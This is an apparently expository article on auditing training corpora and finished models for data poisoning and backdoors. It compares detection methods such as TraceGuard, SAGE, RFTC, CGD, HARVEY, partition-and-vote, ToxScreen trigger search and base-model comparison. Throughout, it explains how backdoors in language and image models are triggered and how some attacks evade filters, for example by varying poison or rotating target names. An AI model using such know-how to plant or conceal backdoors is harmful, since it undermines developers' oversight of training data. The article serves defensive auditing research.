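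A removal also doesn't show that the filter found the poison. Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison from an attack called BadCLIP++. At all four nonzero contamination rates they tested below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but none of the poison. In their main comparison, it had caught every poisoned pair from the same attack. A detection rate measured on one corpus may therefore not hold on another.

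An attack can still work after most of its poison is detected. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate set of training runs, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left attack success at 78.98%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.55%. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether enough poison remains for the attack to succeed.

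### When an audit catches poison no better than chance

If an audit flags poisoned and clean documents at the same rate, a flag gives no information about whether a document is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports nearly this result for a word-frequency filter. The filter caught 4.3–5.4% of the poisoned items when its reference was the exact clean counterpart of the poisoned dataset, while a version with a more ordinary reference flagged 3.6% of the items in a clean dataset.

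No auditor of a web corpus could have a better reference than that, so improving the slice wouldn't have helped here. The filter compared word frequencies, which the poison hardly changed.

The same kinds of filter did much better against more ordinary attacks. Filtering by word frequency caught every poisoned item in a dataset with an inserted trigger word, with no false positives, and every item in a dataset meant to give a model a particular persona. It caught nothing in another dataset, but a language model given a description of the attack caught all of it. Draganov and colleagues used fine-tuning data, and their own poisoned datasets contained no clean items, so the exact rates may not carry over to a few poisoned documents in a web corpus. Still, the results are a good reason to keep simple filters, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence about poison they can't detect.

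### Why a result applies only to the data tested

Most audits score each document separately, but the harm a document does can depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke and colleagues give an example beyond the number lists and bird names described earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited the way they would be graded, each paired with an instruction to do so. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned responses to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the same instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up only a fifth of the training set and the rest was the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7% with the instruction and was 4.5% without it.

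Both training sets had 970 examples, so the second contained far fewer bad ones, yet it produced more than twice the effect. The bird-name experiment showed a larger difference. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, it answered like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%.

The clean data had this effect mainly when it resembled the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the ordinary answers with mathematics problems, the rate of misaligned responses was 6.0%, no higher than with the bad examples alone. A web corpus contains clean text of almost every kind, so it could easily include some that is similar enough to the poisoned data. But the language-model experiments involved fine-tuning two small models on specially made data, and nobody has shown that the effect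 occurs in pretraining.

If it does, adding clean data after an audit could change the outcome, and removing clean data might too. In the ToxicTextCLIP runs, attack success was 78.98% when Li and colleagues removed only the detected poison, and 91.72% when they also removed the clean pairs that TraceGuard had flagged by mistake. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance. An auditor should record hashes of the files tested and repeat the audit if the mixture changes.

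### Planting known poison to measure detection

An auditor can't work out the detection rate from the corpus alone, because any poison the audit missed is among the documents that passed. The usual solution is to plant known poison and measure how much the audit catches, as in the earlier tests of filters and human inspectors. Planting it in a copy of the corpus keeps it out of the training data.

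The rule of three gives the number of planted documents an audit needs. If the audit catches all 300 planted documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of documents like them. If it misses three, the lower limit drops to about 97.4%. To support a claim of 99.9% with the same confidence, the audit would have to catch all of 3,000 planted documents.

Planting all 3,000 documents at once could distort the result, because some methods compare documents with one another, which makes a large group easier or harder to detect than a small one. Twelve runs with 250 new documents each would be closer to the attack in the example.

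A passed audit applies only to the kinds of poison planted in it. The word-frequency filter would have scored 100% if tested only on the inserted trigger word and the persona data, and it might then have been used on the dataset where it caught only about 5% of the poison.

A detection rate averaged over several kinds of poison can also mislead. Li and colleagues put poison from four attacks into one dataset, and TraceGuard detected 70.17% of it. In a second dataset, which mixed the same attacks in different proportions, it detected 85.50%. The rate rose largely because the second dataset had fewer examples of BadCLIP++, which TraceGuard missed almost completely in both. The auditor should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of poison, and measure these rates again after any change to the audit's software. When Li and colleagues replaced the model that TraceGuard uses to represent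 images and text, its detection rate for BadCLIP++ fell from 100% to 1% with one replacement and stayed at 100% with another.

Planted documents don't test whether the reference slice is clean either. Contamination tests by Keenan and colleagues suggest that if the slice contains the attacker's trigger, the audit may miss that trigger and still catch every planted document that uses a different trigger.

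Planting can support a strong conclusion about the kinds of poison it covers. Suppose an audit of the 260 million documents catches all 3,000 planted documents and flags 1% of the corpus. People then read a random 3,000 of the 2.6 million flagged documents and find no poison. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the flagged documents, or fewer than 2,600, are poisoned. Because the audit caught every planted document, they can also be 95% confident that it misses at most one poisoned document in 1,000. If both limits hold, the expected number missed is below three, and the actual number is almost certainly below ten. The chance that both limits hold is at least 90%.

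The reading would take about 150 hours. Without an audit, people would have to read a random sample of about 78 million documents from the whole corpus to reach a similar limit.

### How to word the conclusion

Official guidance shows how much the wording matters. The NSA guidance advises organisations to consider requiring a certificate that a supplier's dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". A supplier who never looked for poison could truthfully sign such a certificate. The guidance also tells organisations to ensure that outside data is not compromised when they take it in, which no audit can establish for a web corpus. Its request to verify "as much as possible" that a dataset contains nothing malicious is more realistic, but a reader still needs to know how much the organisation could verify.

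An overclaiming report of the hypothetical audit above might read:

> The corpus passed an audit with a detection rate of 99.9%. It is free of poisoned data and safe to use for training.

The rate in this version is real, but it describes 3,000 documents that the auditor planted. The audit provides no support for the second sentence. A better statement names the threat, the rate, the confidence and the assumptions:

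The auditor tested this corpus of 260 million documents for one kind of poison, documents in which an unusual trigger string comes before gibberish. The audit caught all 3,000 test documents of this kind, planted 250 at a time in copies of the corpus. This gives 95% confidence in a detection rate of at least 99.9% for similar documents. The audit flagged 1% of the corpus. Readers found no poison in a random sample of 3,000 flagged documents, and the developer removed everything flagged. With at least 90% confidence, fewer than ten documents of this kind remain. This conclusion assumes that real poison would resemble the test documents, that the reference slice contains none of it, that the readers would have recognised it, and that nobody has changed the corpus since. The auditor did not test for other kinds of poison and draws no conclusion about them.

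A developer can compare the limit of ten documents with the number an attack needs. Souly and colleagues failed to create a gibberish backdoor with 100 documents, so a developer training a similar model would have good reason to expect this particular attack to fail with at most ten.

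## Auditing when no clean slice exists

An auditor who can't defend the assumption that a slice is clean has several alternatives. Each relies on some other assumption, because no method can recognise poison without one. The alternatives that take the fewest resources are verifying a few items very carefully and using someone else's model as a reference. If neither is possible, the auditor can look for poison using the corpus alone, limit the effect of any poison during training, or test the finished model. Provenance records and hashes are useful in every case.

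### A few verified items

An auditor can thoroughly check a few dozen items even when checking ten thousand is not feasible. Han and colleagues designed SAGE, published in October 2026, for an auditor who has done this and found some poisoned items. They argue that an auditor can use a few known poisoned examples to decide where to look, whereas one with only clean examples has to treat everything unfamiliar as suspect.

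SAGE converts each image into a list of 256 numbers and measures how similar two lists are. Let *G* be the set of verified images, with *g<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if image *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score of an unverified image *i* is

*ĝ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j* in *G*</sub> exp(*τ* × sim(*i*, *j*)) × *g<sub>j</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j* in *G*</sub> exp(*τ* × sim(*i*, *j*))

An image's score is the poisoned share of the verified set, with images more similar to the scored image counting for more. A larger *τ* gives the most similar images more weight. SAGE removes every image that scores 0.5 or higher.

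The standard set contains 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. An image equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or about 0.09. If *τ* is 13, for example, an image has to be about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned images than to the clean ones to score 0.5, because exp(13 × 0.18) is about 10, which offsets the ten-to-one ratio of clean to poisoned images.

Twenty-two images are far too few to train the model that produces the lists of numbers. Han and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of labelled photographs, so the method still depends on a large outside dataset that the auditor has to trust.

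The SAGE experiments used CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. They covered three attacks, each at three strengths, designed to make a model misclassify one chosen image. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. Attack success rates fell from 15–100% to at most 5%. SAGE discarded no more than 2% of the data, but 35% to 51% of the discarded images were clean, or about 0.5% to 1% of all clean images.

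Other tests went less well. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to reduce attack success from 30% to 10%. For four backdoor attacks that leave labels correct, the success rate fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when Han and colleagues took the same number of clean examples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the examples at random.

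The main obstacle for a web corpus is finding the first poisoned examples. In the CIFAR-10 test, one image in a hundred was poisoned, so an inspector who recognised every poisoned image would need to check about 200 to find two. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, an equally reliable inspector would have to read about two million to find two. The method makes more sense after an incident, when someone has traced bad behaviour to a few documents and wants to find others like them.

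Even then, the remaining poison has to resemble the poison already found. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned items more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat, and they leave the problem for later work. They also did not test what happens when one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned, or whether the method works on text.

### An outside model as the reference

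An auditor who has found no poison can use a model that someone else trained. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning data made up of prompts and responses. Its method, RFTC, has a small outside model answer each prompt, then checks what share of the word pairs in each sentence of the dataset's response also appear in that answer. Checking each sentence separately keeps a short malicious passage from being hidden by a long harmless response. RFTC flags the item as suspect if less than 10% of the word pairs in any one sentence match.

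This step alone flagged 11% to 15% of the clean items. A second step therefore groups the flagged items by the distinctive words in their responses. The program treats the most varied group as clean and discards the other groups, on the assumption that poisoned responses repeat themselves.

To test RFTC, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. In the main tests, RFTC detected 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned items with a false-alarm rate of 0.0%, and attack success fell to zero. However, the poison was fairly conspicuous. In each published example, "Get out of my way!" follows an ordinary translation. In a smaller test with 1% poison, RFTC detected only 65.4% of the poisoned items for one kind of trigger.

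RFTC also discarded 0.04%, 4.74% and 9.42% of the items in the three datasets that contained no poison.

For labelled images, *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* describes a method, CGD, that computes each image's loss under a public CLIP model and under the suspect model early in its training. A high CLIP loss suggests that the label is wrong, while a very low loss under the suspect model suggests that a trigger has made the label too easy to predict. CGD treats images with neither sign, about 70% of the data, as clean. It then retrains the suspect model on them and uses CLIP's predictions to correct the model's behaviour on the most suspicious images.

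Attack success after this treatment averaged 0.2% across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and no more than 1.0% on each of three other datasets. The procedure took 1,154 seconds on CIFAR-10, including 997 seconds to train the suspect model.

The images that CGD selects can also serve as a reference slice for other defences. Three of four repair methods reduced attack success more with the selected images than with a truly clean slice equal to 5% of the training data. This comparison favours the selected images because there were many more of them. The fourth method, I-BAU, is very sensitive to contamination, and it left attack success at 23.3% with the selected images, compared with 17.3% with the clean slice.

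### When the outside model is compromised

The CLIP model in these tests was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images scraped from the web. An auditor who uses it trusts that scraped corpus instead of the one being audited, so it matters how the audit performs if the CLIP model itself has a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues gave RFTC's outside models a backdoor with a different malicious output from the one in the dataset. The first filtering step worked as well as before. They conclude that the method is safe unless the outside model and the dataset contain exactly the same backdoor, but they did not test that case.

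*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* reports such a test, and attack success stayed at 0.6% or lower even when the CLIP model had a backdoor with the same trigger and target as the poisoned data. But the trigger was the simple BadNets patch, which also shows up in the suspect model's own loss, so the method could find it without CLIP. A harder test would use poison that the method can detect only with CLIP's help.

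CGD, a defence guided by CLIP, gives some idea of what happens when the guide is weak. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits. One attack still succeeded 100% of the time, but two others, which could be detected from the suspect model's loss, had little success. On 16 other datasets, including the full ImageNet, CGD reduced attack success to 12.4% or less.

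Two models trained on Common Crawl could realistically share a backdoor, because both may have been trained on the same poisoned pages. A model trained only on older crawls would be safer, but it would assign low probability to many recent pages. A more basic difficulty is that most web pages have neither a label nor a prompt, so the auditor would need another way to decide when the outside model's predictions conflict with a document.

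### Learning the backdoor in order to find it

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use neither outside data nor an outside model. They assume that a model learns poisoned items more easily than clean ones. Their method, HARVEY, trains a model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else, then uses that model to identify the poisoned items.

HARVEY first trains an ordinary model for 20 passes through the data and treats the half of the items with the lowest loss as suspects. It then trains a new model to learn the suspects and unlearn the rest. Any item whose label this model gives a probability above 50% counts as poisoned, and the half of these with the lowest loss become the main suspects for the next round. The split settles after about ten rounds. By then, many clean images from the class the attacker targeted also count as poisoned, so HARVEY uses the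 model from the first round to move them back to the clean set. It then trains a final model on the clean set.

In tests with six attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, HARVEY found about 99.7% of the poisoned images on average, and attack success never exceeded 1.83%. On CIFAR-10, roughly a third of the images it removed were clean, and the procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

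Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the images, so the low-loss half of the data was up to 20% poison from the start. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, an audit would have to halve the suspect set about 19 times, without discarding any of them, before they made up half of what remained. During the first rounds, the new model would mostly learn clean text that is also easy to predict.

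Poison isn't always easier to learn than clean data, either. ABL, an earlier defence, relies on the same assumption, and in the CGD tests it left attack success at 99.6% and 100% for two attacks that change only the labels, not the images. A procedure that concentrates the poison might also fail to learn the backdoor it needs, because some backdoors, like the one in Clarke and colleagues' number lists, form only when the poison is mixed with clean data.

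### Training many models and taking a vote

Another option is to leave the poison in the data and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each item's content determines its part. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the method as also requiring deterministic training, meaning that the same data always produces the same model.

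This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. If an attacker adds one item, it goes into one part, and every other item stays where it was because an item's hash depends only on that item. The other *k* − 1 models have the same training data as before and give the same votes, so one added item can change at most one vote.

If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the leader loses one vote and the rival gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. With a lead of *V* votes before the attack, the lead after *p* poisoned items is at least

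*V* − 2*p*

For 250 poisoned items, *V* must exceed 500 to rule out even a tie. The lead can't be larger than the number of models, so the developer needs at least 501 models, and that is enough only if they all agree. If three quarters of the models choose one answer and the rest all choose another, the lead is half the number of models, and the developer needs more than 1,000 models.

The developer sees only the vote taken after any poisoning. The argument also works in reverse, since removing an item changes at most one vote. If the observed lead is more than 500, removing up to 250 poisoned items would not have changed the answer. An altered item can count twice, because the original disappears from one part and the altered version may appear in another.

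The developer doesn't need a clean slice or any idea of what the trigger is, but does have to assume a limit on the number of poisoned items. The guarantee also applies to one answer at a time, and only when the lead is large enough. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against more than 500 added items. On CIFAR-10 the figure was nine, because a small part of the data is enough to learn to read digits but not to recognise animals and vehicles reliably.

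Language models need far more data than either. Dividing the six trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 training mix among 500 models would give each of them 12 billion. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 12 billion tokens would suit a model with 600 million parameters, and the full mix would suit one with 300 billion. Running all 500 small models would take about as much computation per word as running the large one, but each vote would come from a model with only 600 million parameters.

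The method would handle rare facts worst. A fact that appears in 100 documents can reach at most 100 of the 500 models, so the majority may never learn it. The vote treats that fact the same as a false claim planted in 100 documents. Long answers are also difficult, because the models would have to vote on each word, and a small lead on one word is enough to lose the guarantee for the whole answer. The method seems better suited to small classifiers with few possible outputs, such as those that filter a corpus.

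A more sophisticated voting scheme may not help much. The lethal dose conjecture says that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to be accurate, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* shows that, if the conjecture is true, partitioning and voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

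### Searching a finished model for triggers

A developer who has already trained a model can search the model itself for a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) released about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing such searches. The auditor has the model's weights but not its training data, and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests.

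The simplest search was the most successful. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, but found other strings that bypassed the model's safeguards.

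But the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, so the search shows how well an auditor can recognise a trigger they have already thought to test. Testing 24,000 tokens takes about 3.6 million prompts per model. Those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so searching for even a two-token trigger would be impractical without a way to narrow the candidates.

Some backdoors can also be triggered by phrases related to the intended trigger, so an auditor could discover them by trying one of those phrases. One Llama 3.1 8B model learned to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time.

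A high score may also have nothing to do with a planted trigger. In one Qwen3 4B model meant to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the verdict, so the planted trigger's top rank meant very little. Hughes and colleagues could tell which results were unusual because they had trained a matching clean model for each configuration on the same data without the poison. A real auditor wouldn't have such a model. The researchers propose measuring how strongly a candidate suppresses the model's normal safe behaviour. This removed most of the false candidates, but they conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

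### Comparing a finished model with its earlier version

Some poisoning has no trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) studies models that insert biased content whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing verse. The audit compares a fine-tuned model with its base model.

The auditor starts with a list of 141 tasks. For each task, the program measures how much the base model's and the fine-tuned model's predictions of the next token differ, and it keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so the program then samples 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks. It reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

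The audit identified the correct task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama 3.1 8B models and 61 of 108 Qwen2.5 7B models. Many of the missed attacks hardly worked. The audit identified the correct task in 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the biased content in at least 60% of their responses. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

The audit doesn't need clean fine-tuned models, though the team used them to measure false alarms. They also tried a version with access to the models' internal states and to clean fine-tuned models for comparison. This version ranked the right task in the top three for all 108 Llama models, but an auditor using it would need clean fine-tuned models, which are almost as hard to obtain as clean data.

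When the poisoned task was left off the list, the audit usually failed, and it passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. One attack also avoided detection by rotating among five names for the same target, so that no single name appeared often enough. Rewording the test prompts reduced correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because it also weakened the attacks.

For web data, the audit's biggest limitation is its reliance on the base model. If the pretraining corpus was poisoned, the base and fine-tuned models may both have learned the poison, and comparing them could show no difference. Someone who trains from scratch on scraped text has no earlier model to compare with. The audit is much more useful for a developer who trusts an existing model and wants to check what fine-tuning did to it.

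### How far to rely on the reported results

Good results in the paper that introduces a defence are weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, and about 5% reported running time.

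The team then ran 15 defences themselves in more than 3,000 experiments on images. Most defences that worked on simple datasets failed on ImageNet-1K, either by leaving the backdoor in place or by destroying the model's accuracy. ABL, which relies on the same assumption as HARVEY, destroyed the model's accuracy. The clustering defence by Jin and colleagues had kept attack success below 1% in most of their own tests, but in the team's experiments BadNets still succeeded 93.8% of the time against it on CIFAR-100.

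These experiments also provide evidence about Meta-Sift that is independent of its designers. It was the only defence that held up on ImageNet-1K, with attack success of 1% or less and accuracy of about 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it left the model with an accuracy of about 13%, even when the data contained no poison. These uneven results make it hard to predict how Meta-Sift would behave on a new kind of data.

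Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings, which they accept probably underestimates how well some of them work. They did not run SAGE, RFTC, CGD or HARVEY, so the only results for those four still come from their designers. An auditor should test any of the four on planted poison before using it.

The voting guarantee is different because it is proven and covers attackers who know about the defence. The table compares the options, but its compute figures come from different machines and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

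| Approach | What the auditor trusts | Guarantee | Cost | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few verified items (SAGE) | The verification, an outside image collection, and the likeness of unknown poison to known poison | None | 30 minutes of training, then 4 minutes per 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
| Outside language model (RFTC) | A model without the same backdoor, and repetition in the poisoned responses | None | One short answer per item from a small model, then clustering | Fine-tuning data for a model with 7 billion parameters |
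| Outside image model (CGD) | A CLIP model that knows the subject, itself trained on scraped data | None | Under 3 minutes on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training | Full ImageNet, over a million images |
| Learning the backdoor (HARVEY) | That poison is easier to learn than clean data | None | About 1.8 times ordinary training | 100,000 images |
| Partition and vote | A limit on the number of poisoned items | An answer can't change if its lead is more than twice that limit | More than 500 models to tolerate 250 items, all of them run for every answer | 60,000 images |
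| Trigger search (ToxScreen) | A list that includes the trigger, and knowledge of the unwanted behaviour | None | About 3.6 million prompts per model | 70 billion parameters |
| Comparison with a base model (Localize-and-Detect) | The base model, and a list that includes the poisoned task | None | About 2 minutes per task on one H100 to generate the fine-tuned model's responses | 14 billion parameters |
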